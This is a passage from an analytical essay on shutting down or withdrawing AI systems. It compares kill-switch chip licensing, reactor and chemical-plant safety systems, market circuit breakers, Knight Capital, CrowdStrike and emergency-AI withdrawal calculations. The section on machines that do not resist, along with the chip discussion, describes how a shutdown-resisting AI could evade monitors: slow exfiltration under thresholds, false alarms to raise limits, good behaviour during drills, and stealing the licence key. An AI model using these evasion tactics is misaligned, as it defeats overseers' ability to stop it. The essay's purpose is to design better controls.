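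Installing enough of these chips could take most of a decade. Designing and testing a secure circuit might take two or three years, and owners would keep using older chips after that. Suppose 10 million unlicensed chips are in use when the first licensed ones go on sale, and owners retire the old ones at a steady rate over six years. After three years, 5 million would remain, enough to run 625,000 copies of a one-terabyte model. By then, licensed chips might provide nearly all the world's computing power, but an escaped AI would need only a few unlicensed ones. Governments could shorten the wait by buying back old chips or registering them and watching the largest collections.

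The scheme would also give whoever held the key enormous power. A manufacturer could renew licences quickly but would have a commercial reason not to refuse. A single government could use the key to cut off its rivals. Alternatively, several parties could each hold part of the key. If three of five had to approve each renewal, no single party could stop the world's chips, but at least three would have to refuse before a dangerous system stopped. If all five had to approve, any one of them could stop the dangerous system, but could also stop everyone else's chips by mistake or as a threat.

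Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, publicly opposed built-in kill switches in August 2025, arguing that they would give hackers a weakness to exploit. It had a commercial interest in saying so, because Chinese officials had just questioned it about possible remote shutdown features in chips it sold in China. But the concern is reasonable, because an AI that stole the key could renew its own licences and let everyone else's expire. A country that feared a foreign shutdown would also have good reason to make its own chips without the circuit.

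## How fast reactors, markets and software companies stop their own systems

Licensed AI chips are still a proposal, but other industries have used emergency stops in real incidents. Nuclear reactors and futures exchanges have stopped within seconds of a danger sign because the stop was automatic. A trading firm and a software company that relied on people to find the fault took 45 and 78 minutes, respectively, to stop their systems.

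### Nuclear reactors

A reactor makes heat by a chain reaction, in which atoms split and release particles that split more atoms. Control rods absorb those particles. If sensors detect a dangerous condition, the protection system pushes all the rods into the core without waiting for an operator, and the chain reaction stops within seconds.

After a reactor stops, its fuel keeps producing *decay heat* because the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive. This is roughly 6% or 7% of the reactor's full heat output at first, and still around 0.5% a day later. One day after stopping, a reactor that makes 2,000 megawatts of heat at full power would therefore still need to get rid of about 10 megawatts.

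The reactors at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down successfully, but a disaster still followed. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, which draws on about 180 experts, three of the plant's six reactors were running when the earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011. Sensors detected the shaking, and the protection system shut all three down. The earthquake also cut the plant's outside electricity, so diesel generators started automatically to keep the cooling systems working.

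About 50 minutes later, a wave that reached 14 to 15 metres came over seawalls designed for 5.5 metres. It flooded the generators and electrical equipment, and five of the six reactors lost their main power. Within about 15 minutes, three of those five had also lost their batteries. By 21:51, seven hours after the shutdown, radiation in reactor 1's building was high, a sign of possible damage to its core. Workers did not begin pumping fresh water into that reactor until 04:00 the next morning. The fuel melted in all three reactors that had been running. The government did not announce that they were in a "cold shutdown state" until 16 December.

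In *Understanding the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, the plant's operator, TEPCO, also blames the accident on a failure of cooling. The chain reaction had ended well before the tsunami arrived, so a faster shutdown would have made no difference.

Without instruments, the operators assumed that reactor 2 had lost its cooling. About 11 hours passed before a team could enter the equipment room and confirm that the cooling was working, which freed the managers to concentrate on reactor 1. People who halt an AI could lose time in the same way if their only record of what its programs are doing is on the machines they have just switched off.

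### Process safety time

A refinery or chemical plant usually has a *safety instrumented system*, which works separately from the ordinary controls. A sensor measures something such as pressure, and a small computer closes a valve if the reading exceeds a limit.

Engineers design each of these protections around the *process safety time*. The industrial users' association EEMUA defines it as the time between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the protection doesn't act (EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*). In IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, the period instead ends at the last moment when action can still prevent the event (quoted in Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time*). In a tank where a chemical reaction is speeding up, that moment may come minutes before the explosion, because after that point closing the inlet no longer stops the reaction.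 This second definition is almost the same as harm time.

Part of the process safety time passes before the protection can react. The *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) of PTQ, a trade magazine for refiners, separates the time until the reading reaches the limit from the time left to respond. Suppose a tank's cooling fails at noon, the pressure reaches the limit at 12:04, and nothing can save the tank after 12:10. The process safety time is ten minutes, but the sensor, computer and valve have only six minutes to respond. In *Configuring the safety program*, Siemens tells its customers to assume the longest response time their equipment can have and to make sure that it is shorter than the process safety time.

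Most engineers also want a margin, because valves begin to stick and sensors slow down as dirt builds up. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, cites the rule of thumb that the response should take less than half the time left after the reading reaches the limit, which would be three minutes for the tank.

Dearden finds the figure of one half somewhat arbitrary. It is right for equipment whose response time could double before anyone renews it, for example by growing 7% a year for ten years. An electrical switch hardly slows and needs a much smaller allowance. He would prefer engineers to estimate how much each part will slow down, then check the estimate against times measured in regular tests.

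The same rule can apply to an AI, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose an agent in a closed test network takes 60 minutes to get from its first forbidden connection to sending out the last piece of a stolen file. A monitor raises the alarm after ten minutes, which leaves 50. Under the 50% rule, the response has to finish within 25 minutes of the alarm.

If the responders take the full 30 minutes that OpenAI's rule allows and the halt itself takes 35 seconds, the response lasts almost 31 minutes. The AI would stop in time, but with too little margin. If the engineer on call didn't answer and a colleague needed 20 minutes to take over, the file would be gone. Even a monitor that raised the alarm at the first connection would not quite leave enough margin, because the response would take just over half of the 60 minutes. A monitor that paused the agent by itself would easily leave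 enough.

With AI, the margin also has to allow for harm that gets faster, which a chemical plant rarely faces. In the British Zero Energy test, for example, the typical break-in took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra but 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra. A company that needed 20 hours to stop an intrusion would have met the 50% rule for the first model but been more than four and a half hours too late for the second. A developer therefore has to recalculate the time available for every new model, whereas a tank's owner can mostly rely on the old figure until the process changes.

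### Pausing a market

In a stock market crash, falling prices can lead people and trading programs to sell, which pushes prices down further. *Circuit breakers* are rules that stop trading automatically for a fixed time so that buyers can return.

In the United States, market-wide circuit breakers can stop trading when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close, according to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024). A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 pm stops trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day, according to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. The 7% rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the Covid pandemic spread, and the SEC made the circuit breakers permanent in 2022.

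A much shorter pause helped to end the crash of 6 May 2010, which began in the E-mini, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that a fund manager's program sold about 35,000 of these contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 pm. CME Group, which runs the exchange, testified that the price then fell 12.75 points in about half a second. That drop triggered an automatic pause at 2:45:28.

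The pause lasted five seconds. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, "prices stabilized", according to the official report that Drum (2010) quotes, and the price then rose by more than 40 points. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, but nobody had to find it or switch it off, because the exchange had paused trading in the one place where all the sellers met. OpenAI's switch for research models works on a similar principle.

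The pause covered only that contract. Many individual shares trade on other exchanges, and some of them kept falling, a few to a single cent. The exchanges later cancelled thousands of these trades, a remedy unavailable to a hospital whose computers have been erased. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, regulators introduced circuit breakers for single stocks that June and approved a more refined version in 2012. The newer version prevents trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes.

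A committee advising the regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if important news broke during a crash (FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*). Whoever sets the length of an automatic pause has to guess how long people will need. Five seconds was enough for buyers to come back, but nobody could investigate an AI agent in that time. A pause for an agent would have to last until somebody approved the restart.

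### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a faulty program. These details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight had installed new software on the computers that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight. That computer still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When the market opened at 9:30 am, a new type of order activated the old program, which kept sending orders without checking whether it had already bought or sold enough. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

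From 8:01 am, a Knight system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the old program and reported an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. As soon as the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that collected trades from several sources, but they could not quickly tell where the trades were coming from.

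Knight stayed connected to the exchanges while its technicians looked for the fault. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven computers that were working properly, which made matters worse because the old program then started on those computers too. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the order system when it behaved strangely, and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

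Each minute of delay cost about $10 million on average. The staff could have prevented most of that loss without understanding the fault, because disconnecting all eight computers would have stopped the orders whichever one was causing them. OpenAI's staff faced a similar choice with the alert of 27 June 2026.

Knight had given the account a limit of $2 million but had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. By the end, the account had contributed to unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting shares bought and shares sold. If these positions had built up at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. At that rate, even an automatic stop set at $200 million would have halted the orders within a minute and a half. Knight already used such a stop for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

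### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike sells security software that companies install on their computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it released a faulty update that crashed Windows machines, and it withdrew the update 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that more than eight million devices crashed in that time. The outage grounded flights and disrupted banks and hospitals.

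Seventy-eight minutes is quick for a company that has to notice a problem, trace it to its own product and reverse a worldwide release. But the update harmed each machine almost as soon as it arrived, so withdrawing it protected only the machines that had not yet received it.

The crashed machines could not stay online long enough to download the corrected file, so people had to repair many of them by hand (CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts*). By the evening of 24 July, California time, the number of Windows machines online had recovered to more than 97% of its level the week before the update, and by the evening of 29 July to about 99% (CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub*, 2024). Going from 97% to 99% took almost as long as reaching 97%, though the number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

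CrowdStrike released new versions of its main software in stages, beginning with its own computers. It did not stage the smaller updates it used to keep up with new threats, because it relied on an automatic check. A bug in that check let a faulty update through. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of the machines and waited two hours, about 80,000 might have crashed instead of eight million. It has since promised to release these smaller updates gradually too.

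AI developers can use the same method when a model might cause harm faster than they can stop it. Releasing a model or a new tool to a few users first limits how much can go wrong before the developer stops it, though it doesn't shorten the time needed to stop it. This works for accidents and widespread misuse, but it is much less effective against a harm that needs only one copy of the model.

### What the fast stops have in common

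| System | What triggers the stop | Who decides | Time to stop | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors at Fukushima, 2011 | Shaking above a set level | The protection system | Seconds | Decay heat, which needed cooling for months |
| Chemical plant | A reading such as pressure passes a limit | The safety system | Seconds to minutes, depending on the valves | Heat and pressure already in the equipment |
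| E-mini contract, 2010 | A sudden fall in price | The exchange's computers | Almost immediate | The selling program ran for over five more minutes |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Nothing set in advance | Staff | About 45 minutes | Unwanted shares worth billions |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Nothing set in advance | Staff | 78 minutes | Crashed machines, some for more than a week |

Each fast stop in the table has a measurable trigger, acts automatically and puts the system in a state already known to be fairly safe. Owners can also test these stops regularly. Present AI systems only partly meet these conditions.

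Reactor pressure and share prices can be measured, so people can agree on a limit before an emergency. Some dangerous AI behaviour is just as easy to measure, such as an outside connection made by an agent that should have no internet access. An automatic stop triggered by such a connection could have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face if OpenAI had been monitoring the route the agents used.

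Setting a limit is harder for an agent that needs the internet for its work, because a harmful message can look like an ordinary one. No instrument measures an AI's intentions either, so under the AI Kill Switch Act, for example, people would have to judge case by case whether a model was pursuing an unintended goal. Developers can make a shutdown work more like a plant's safety system by choosing measurable triggers, such as the amount of data sent out, the number of passwords used or the money spent.

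**Automatic action.** Designers of chemical plants generally assume that an operator who responds to an alarm can reduce a risk by at most a factor of ten, and only with training, written instructions and enough time. They use automatic systems when they need a larger reduction. Most protection against a dangerous AI still depends on a person responding to an alarm. At OpenAI, for example, someone has to decide to use the 35-second switch.

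Automatic stops are common in markets and nuclear plants partly because people know how much disruption a false stop causes and have accepted it in advance. A false stop in a market loses traders 15 minutes, and pausing a research job by mistake may lose about as little time.

**Many machines have a known safe state, which is to stop.** Analog Devices gives the example of a safety system that stops a motor from spinning, "unless it's a flying airplane". A model answering questions in a laboratory can also be stopped safely, but stopping an agent halfway through moving a clinic's appointments, as in the earlier example, could do harm. Cutting the power to its room in the data centre could do even more.

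The developer or customer therefore has to decide beforehand what each agent should leave behind when it stops, just as plant engineers specify which valves should open and which should close. They also need people to look for programs the agent started and messages it sent, much as a reactor needs cooling after it shuts down.

Plant operators test their safety systems at fixed intervals, for example every year, and measure how long each part takes. Knight reviewed its controls in 2011, but it mainly confirmed that existing controls worked as intended and did not consider what would happen if the order system itself went wrong.

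Tests can also cause accidents. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 because part of the firm kept using data from a weekend test when trading opened on Monday.

An AI developer could give a harmless agent a forbidden task at an unannounced hour, then measure the time until the last copy stopped. It would need to repeat this drill many times. If 20 drills all finish in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 drills without a failure. Running that many is practical for an automatic stop, which the developer can test every night, but hardly for one that requires waking an engineer. Developers rarely publish the results of complete drills.

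### Machines that do not resist

One objection to these comparisons is that none of the machines had a reason to prevent the stop. A reactor does not hide its temperature, and Knight's program did not try to reconnect itself. An AI that wanted to keep running could send data out slowly enough to stay below the limit that triggers a shutdown, set off false alarms until people raised that limit, or behave well whenever it suspected a drill.

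Such an AI would weaken some of the four conditions more than others. The trigger depends on a measurement, so the AI must not be able to change the reading. Test results would also be less informative, because 300 successful drills are weak evidence of how an AI that can recognise a drill would behave in a real shutdown. Automatic action would be less affected, since a circuit breaker trips without a human decision that the AI could influence, but the AI could still attack the computer that controls the breaker.

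Safety engineers have some experience with people who try to prevent a shutdown. In 2017, intruders put malicious software, later called Triton, on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Luckily, the intruders made a mistake, but it also helped that the controllers were built to stop the plant when they detected a fault in themselves. They shut the plant down, which led investigators to the software. A monitor for AI agents could similarly pause the agents whenever it loses contact with its sensors.

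Traders who expect a circuit breaker to halt trading may hurry to sell first, which can bring the halt on sooner. Economists call this the magnet effect, and the evidence for it is mixed. But once the halt begins, traders cannot trade on that exchange, whereas an AI that is shut down in one place can keep operating if it has a copy elsewhere.

The objection therefore limits what we can conclude from the successes, because a stop that takes seconds in a reactor may take far longer, or fail, against an AI that resists it. The failures are much better evidence about stopping an AI. Knight's program had no aims and could not hide, yet it ran for 45 minutes while experienced staff could see that something was wrong. People who had prepared no better than Knight would probably need longer to stop an AI that resisted.

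## Withdrawing an AI that was built for an emergency

An AI that people depend on can be hard to withdraw even if it doesn't resist. This is often true of an AI built for an emergency, such as the one that planned the dam gates in the earlier flood example.

Suppose an epidemic will begin to exceed the capacity of a region's hospitals in 30 days. The health authority rushes an AI into service to decide where ventilators, nurses and patients should go. Planners used to do this by hand, and would need ten days to collect the figures and produce a plan. Disconnecting the AI from the region's 60 hospitals would take a day.

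### What haste changes

Normally, the authority might compare the AI's decisions with the planners' for six months before relying on it. In this emergency, it tests the AI for a week, mostly on records from large city hospitals. If the AI underestimates what small rural hospitals need, the authority may not find out until patients arrive there.

The authority also gives the AI wide permissions. Asking a manager to approve every delivery would take too long, so the AI places orders directly in the hospitals' supply systems. A bad order can take effect before anyone reads it.

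The authority begins to depend on the AI almost immediately. The planners move to other urgent work, and the hospitals stop sending them daily reports because the AI reads the hospitals' records directly. After a few weeks, the authority may still count the planners as its fallback even though they no longer have current figures or recent practice.

The head of the authority also faces a harder choice than an engineer watching a research job. Patients may die if she leaves a faulty AI running, and others may die if she withdraws it. In the earlier calculation for alarms, a missed escape did far more harm than a needless stop, so responders did best to stop on slight suspicion. If a needless withdrawal would kill as many people as a missed fault, the same formula puts the threshold for withdrawal at a 50% chance that the AI is faulty.

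### Weighing the AI against the gap

On average, withdrawing the AI is the better choice if

expected loss from leaving the AI on > expected loss from the emergency during the gap + lasting loss of performance.

Withdrawing the AI can leave a gap between when it stops its work and when the fallback is running. It also causes a lasting loss if the fallback does the job less well than the AI did, or if the AI later returns with some of its abilities removed.

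Suppose the authority discovers signs of the rural fault and puts the chance that it is real at 20%. If it is real, it will cause 300 deaths, so the expected loss from leaving the AI on is 60 deaths. A plan made by hand would be somewhat less efficient and lead to 25 more deaths over the epidemic. Each day without any plan would lead to 15 more.

If the authority orders the withdrawal on day 12, the planners have their plan by day 23, a week before they need it. Withdrawal is then better, because it loses 25 lives and keeping the AI loses 60. If the order comes on day 24, the plan is ready on day 35, after five days of the epidemic without one. Those days add 75 deaths to the 25, for a total of 100, so the authority does better to keep the AI and watch it closely. With these numbers, withdrawal stops being the better choice between day 21 and day 22, although the evidence about the fault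 is the same throughout.

If further checks on day 24 raise the chance of the fault to 40%, leaving the AI on would cause 120 deaths on average, and withdrawing it would again be right, even with the gap.

### The last day on which the fallback can still be ready

The latest useful withdrawal can be worked out before the AI goes into service:

latest useful withdrawal = deadline of the threat − lead time of the fallback − stop time.

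For the hospitals, this is day 19 (30 − 10 − 1). A later withdrawal may still be the less harmful choice, but it leaves a gap. The stop time here is counted from the order to withdraw, so the authority also has to notice the fault and decide by day 19.

The result is very sensitive to the state of the fallback:

| State of the fallback | Lead time | Latest useful withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Planners still practise every week | 5 days | Day 24 |
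| As first estimated | 10 days | Day 19 |
| Planners have lost the skill and need retraining | 16 days | Day 13 |
| Hospitals have dismantled the old reporting system | 25 days | Day 4 |
| The system is gone and the planners have left | 35 days | None; it would have been six days before the start |

Skills fade while the AI is running, so the last day on which withdrawing it would still be useful can get earlier the longer it runs. If the lead time starts at ten days and grows by half a day for every day of dependence, that date moves from day 19 to day 12. On day 12, an authority still relying on its original estimate would think it had another week.

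The formula assumes that work on the fallback starts only after the AI has stopped. If the planners can prepare while the AI is still running, they need to begin by day 20, and the order to stop it can wait until day 29. It therefore makes sense to call the planners back at the first serious doubt and investigate the fault while they prepare. If the doubt proves unfounded, the authority has wasted ten days of the planners' time.

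### Mythos and the defenders' head start

Nobody is publicly known to have withdrawn an AI while it was fighting a catastrophe. The nearest case is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company gave to about 50 organisations in April 2026 so they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic says the programme, Project Glasswing, is meant to give defenders "a head start".

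Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) said the company expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. It announced about 150 new partners, including power, water and healthcare organisations, and estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* also refers to a "limited window". Both companies sell AI models, so they gain if defenders feel hurried, but the British tests of 2026 support the view that attackers' tools were improving fast.

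Ten days after that announcement, the government's export order led Anthropic to cut off Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, along with the public model Fable 5. Fortune (2026) mentions reports that the White House gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, which is far too little time to hand work over in an orderly way.

Defenders had several fallbacks. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reports that some early partners kept Mythos Preview. More than 125 security leaders signed a letter complaining that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. But they also argued that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi, could replicate the capability in dispute, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). One signer, the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, told Axios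 that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a complete autonomous attack. The substitutes were therefore worse for defenders who wanted to test their networks against such attacks than for those who were only looking for flaws.

The government restored access in stages. Its order required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). For Mythos 5, a second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners" and the foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic. According to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, this let the government return the model to organisations that defend critical infrastructure while it was still negotiating about Fable 5, which the letter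 did not mention.

*US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies and institutions were to regain access this way. Anthropic was still negotiating access for the programme's other partners on 30 June, the day before the public got Fable 5 back. The exemption favoured American organisations, although the June expansion covered more than 15 countries and a flaw in foreign software can be just as dangerous.

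### What the interruption cost

The interruption soon drew claims of harm. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that the interruption left less time to prepare for AI-assisted attacks, and that blunt restrictions could slow repairs. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government over "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). These are predictions and allegations rather than measurements, and the lawsuit concerns a company's income, not cyber defence.

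The loss appears modest from the available figures. Fourteen days is 4% to 8% of the 6 to 12 months that Anthropic expected defenders to have. Patching flaws had also become slower than finding them. Shivam reports in *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000+ vulnerabilities, flags security bottleneck* that Mythos Preview had found more than 23,000 vulnerabilities in open-source software when maintainers had patched only 97 of them. A serious one took about two weeks to patch on average.

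The queue of flaws waiting to be checked was still there months later. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that by 8 October Anthropic had checked about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws by hand. That is roughly 1,000 a month since the programme began, so the checkers had plenty to do in June without new findings. In early November, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 publicly recorded fixes out of 37,966 findings. His count may miss unannounced repairs that companies made to their own software.

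The loss was probably larger for organisations that had just joined, because they had not yet built up a queue of findings to work through. Many partners also used Mythos Preview to write patches, so any that lost access would have been slower at patching, which was the bottleneck for everyone.

There was also a lasting loss, at least for the public model. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that after Fable 5 returned with its stricter safeguards, some users complained that it blocked basic biology questions. This was mostly an annoyance, but for an AI that was planning the response to an epidemic, a new block on biology questions could do more harm than the interruption itself.

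The Mythos suspension is not a catastrophe case, because the model was not running hospitals or a power grid, the date of the threat was vague, and the repairs it had helped to make kept working after Anthropic switched it off. The suspension shows how a partial return can work, but little about withdrawing a system that lives depend on from hour to hour.

### The swine flu campaign of 1976

The American vaccination campaign of 1976 was a hasty response that its managers had to stop before they knew whether the emergency would come. In February, laboratories identified a new influenza virus, similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, in army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. Tests showed that it had spread to more than 200 people there. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), David Sencer, who directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC), and his colleague Donald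 Millar explain why they felt so rushed. Manufacturers grew vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and normally slaughtered the roosters at the end of the season, after which production could not resume for several months.

President Ford announced in March that the government would vaccinate the whole country, and vaccination began on 1 October. In the third week of November, a doctor in Minnesota reported that a vaccinated patient had Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that causes paralysis. *Starting and Stopping*, a chapter of Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg's study of the campaign, recounts that the CDC physician who took the state's first call showed no interest in a single case. Minnesota, Alabama and New Jersey then reported more cases.

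On 16 December Sencer telephoned the assistant secretary for health, who happened to be having lunch at the White House. The assistant secretary walked down the hall to ask the president and announced the suspension that afternoon. Suspending the campaign was quick, but noticing the problem and becoming confident enough to act had taken about four weeks. The campaign vaccinated 6.4 million people in the second week of November and 2.3 million in the second week of December. If the weekly number fell steadily in between, more than ten million people were vaccinated after the first report.

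*Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* gives the later estimate of about ten extra cases per million vaccinations. Sencer and Millar count 45 million people vaccinated, which would mean about 450 extra cases. Roughly 100 of these would have followed vaccinations given after the first report.

Longer testing would probably not have revealed the danger. In *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, Edwin Kilbourne, the virologist who developed the vaccine strain, mentions a trial of 3,000 people. If the vaccine caused ten extra cases per million people, a trial of that size would have a 3% chance of including even one. A 95% chance would require about 300,000 people, and doctors would still have to distinguish that case from those that occur without vaccination. A rare fault in an AI may likewise appear only once the system is in wide use, so an authority that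 skips some testing needs to monitor the system more carefully afterwards.

Sencer and Millar think continuing the vaccinations would have been right if swine flu had been spreading, because the protection would have far outweighed the small risk. The decision rule gives the same answer. Suppose the vaccine would have saved 200 lives per million people vaccinated in a pandemic. Early estimates put the risk of death from the syndrome at about one in two million. If we count only deaths, vaccination was worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic was above one in 400.

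By December there had been almost no swine flu outside Fort Dix for ten months, so the chance may well have been lower. Officials also had reason to stop because they could not describe the risk on a consent form until somebody had measured it.

*Reflections*, a later chapter of the same study, argues that Sencer combined two decisions with different deadlines. Only the order to make vaccine was urgent, because of the eggs. The decision to vaccinate everyone could have waited for a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a certain size. Leading sceptics of the campaign told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak.

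Kilbourne opposed stockpiling the vaccine, and other officials feared that the flu would spread faster than a campaign could start. By the date rule, a stockpile is enough only if the trigger comes at least two months before people need protection, and neither side could know whether it would come that early. As with a stockpiled vaccine, an authority could build and test an emergency AI immediately but withhold permission for it to act until a defined event occurs.

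The case for vaccinating everybody also left out harm from the vaccine itself. A scientist told Neustadt and Fineberg that the government's advisers had in effect considered four outcomes: a pandemic or none, with or without a vaccination campaign. They saw avoidable harm only in a pandemic without a campaign. Someone who justifies an AI built in a hurry by comparing it only with doing nothing about the emergency likewise leaves out the harm the AI could do.

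Stopping the swine flu vaccinations also left people at high risk without their usual flu protection. The government had asked manufacturers to combine these people's swine flu vaccine with one against A/Victoria, the ordinary strain then circulating, and the December moratorium covered influenza vaccines generally. On 7 February, 53 days later, the government announced that they could be vaccinated against A/Victoria again. A hospital could similarly lose its ordinary booking system if it built that system into an emergency AI and then had to withdraw the AI.

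### When stopping brings the problem back

Stopping the swine flu campaign did little harm because the threat had not arrived. Research on solar geoengineering deals with the opposite case, in which the threat keeps growing while the remedy holds off its effects. Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example with tiny particles sprayed into the stratosphere. Nobody has tried it on a scale that would change the global climate, so researchers rely mainly on models to study what would happen if it were stopped.

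The particles would fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so somebody would have to keep replacing them. The carbon dioxide would remain in the air and might still be increasing. If the spraying stopped, the suppressed warming would return quickly. Researchers call this *termination shock*.

In 2013, Jones and colleagues compared simulations of such a stop from eleven climate models. In each simulation, carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year for 50 years, or 64% in total, while a slightly dimmer sun cancelled the warming. When the modellers restored the sun to full strength, temperatures rose rapidly and sea ice shrank. If a real programme were holding back 1°C of warming and 0.7°C of it returned within ten years, the Earth would warm nearly three times as fast as it has recently, and farmers and wildlife would have much less time to adapt. If the programme were holding back only 0.2°C,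 people might hardly notice the end of it.

Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that termination shock is less likely than many people assume. The particles last long enough to give countries some months to resume spraying, and a few powerful countries could keep spare equipment. This works well against an accident or an attack on the aircraft, but it doesn't help if people want to stop because the particles themselves are doing harm. In that case, the safe course is to reduce the spraying over decades while removing the cause of the warming. Similarly, a second copy of an AI is a fallback against a fire in a data centre but not against a fault in the model.

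Mythos mostly helped people make lasting repairs, so withdrawing it did not undo them. An AI that continuously blocks attacks on unrepaired software would be more like geoengineering, because its protection would end when it was withdrawn. Suppose a company learns of 80 new flaws a month but repairs only 30, because the AI is blocking every attack on the rest. After a year, withdrawing the AI would expose 600 unrepaired flaws at once, compared with 50 after the first month. The company can limit that number by continuing to make repairs even while the AI seems to make them unnecessary.

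### Keeping withdrawal possible

**A maintained fallback** is the most direct protection, but it often takes the most resources. The health authority could keep six of its 20 planners producing a plan by hand for part of the region. If that cut the lead time from ten days to four, the AI could be usefully withdrawn as late as day 25 instead of day 19. However, the hospitals urgently need those six experienced people elsewhere.

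Software can be a cheaper fallback than people. Security executives told ITPro that companies should list which important processes depend on which AI models and arrange alternatives from other providers. A different developer matters because models from the same developer may share a fault, and one government order can remove several of them, as happened to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But an alternative untested on the actual work may need many days of adjustment.

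Permissions can also expire unless somebody renews them. The authority could let the AI place orders only until day 15, which would force a decision while the planners still had time to take over. After the swine flu campaign, Congress's auditors recommended a similar measure, formal reviews at fixed points. In *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg add that officials should say before they begin what evidence would make them change course and what they would do instead. Ford had announced the campaign with no condition except uncertainty about the pandemic, so he had little basis for reconsidering it that summer.

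An expiring permission creates a risk of stopping the AI by mistake. If the authority has to renew the permission every week for eight weeks and has a 1% chance of missing each renewal, the chance of at least one lapse is about 8%. Expiry should therefore start a handover to the planners instead of cutting the AI off at once, and no renewal should fall due at the height of the epidemic.

The authority may be able to avoid choosing between a faulty AI and no plan by reducing the AI's role. On day 24, when a full withdrawal would cause more deaths than it prevented, the authority could withdraw the AI from only the ten rural hospitals. If planners could cover them in two days, the rest of the region would keep its plan and the suspected fault would do much less damage. The authority could also let the AI recommend orders but not place them. Checking 600 orders a day at three minutes each would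 take 30 hours of work a day, or about four managers. Running two methods side by side also creates new mistakes, such as sending the same ventilator to two places.

The authority could test the estimated lead time by rehearsing the handover, switching the AI off for two hours while the planners run the region. Before day 30 this would take little more than staff time. At the peak, on the figures above, two hours without any plan would lead to about one death, so the authority should rehearse early. A two-hour drill can't show how well the planners would cope when tired in the second week.

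All these measures give grounds for objecting to the whole approach, because a system that has to stay easy to remove may handle the emergency less well. It has fewer permissions, has to wait for approvals, and takes staff that its fallback also needs. Kilbourne made a similar argument against stockpiling, that a campaign officials could easily call off might also start too late.

How much weight the objection deserves depends on the chance that the AI will have to go. Suppose an emergency would cause $10 billion of damage if nobody responded. An AI with unlimited permissions and no fallback would reduce this to $1 billion, but if it failed and had to go, the whole $10 billion would follow. A more restricted AI with a maintained fallback would leave $2 billion of damage if it worked and $4 billion if people had to withdraw it. If q is the chance of withdrawal, the restricted system is better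 on average when

2(1 − q) + 4q < 1(1 − q) + 10q,

which means when q is above one in seven, or about 14%. For a system that its builders tested for a week, 14% does not seem a high estimate. It would be high for one that had already worked through several similar emergencies, so an authority could reasonably start with the restricted version and widen its permissions as the evidence improved.

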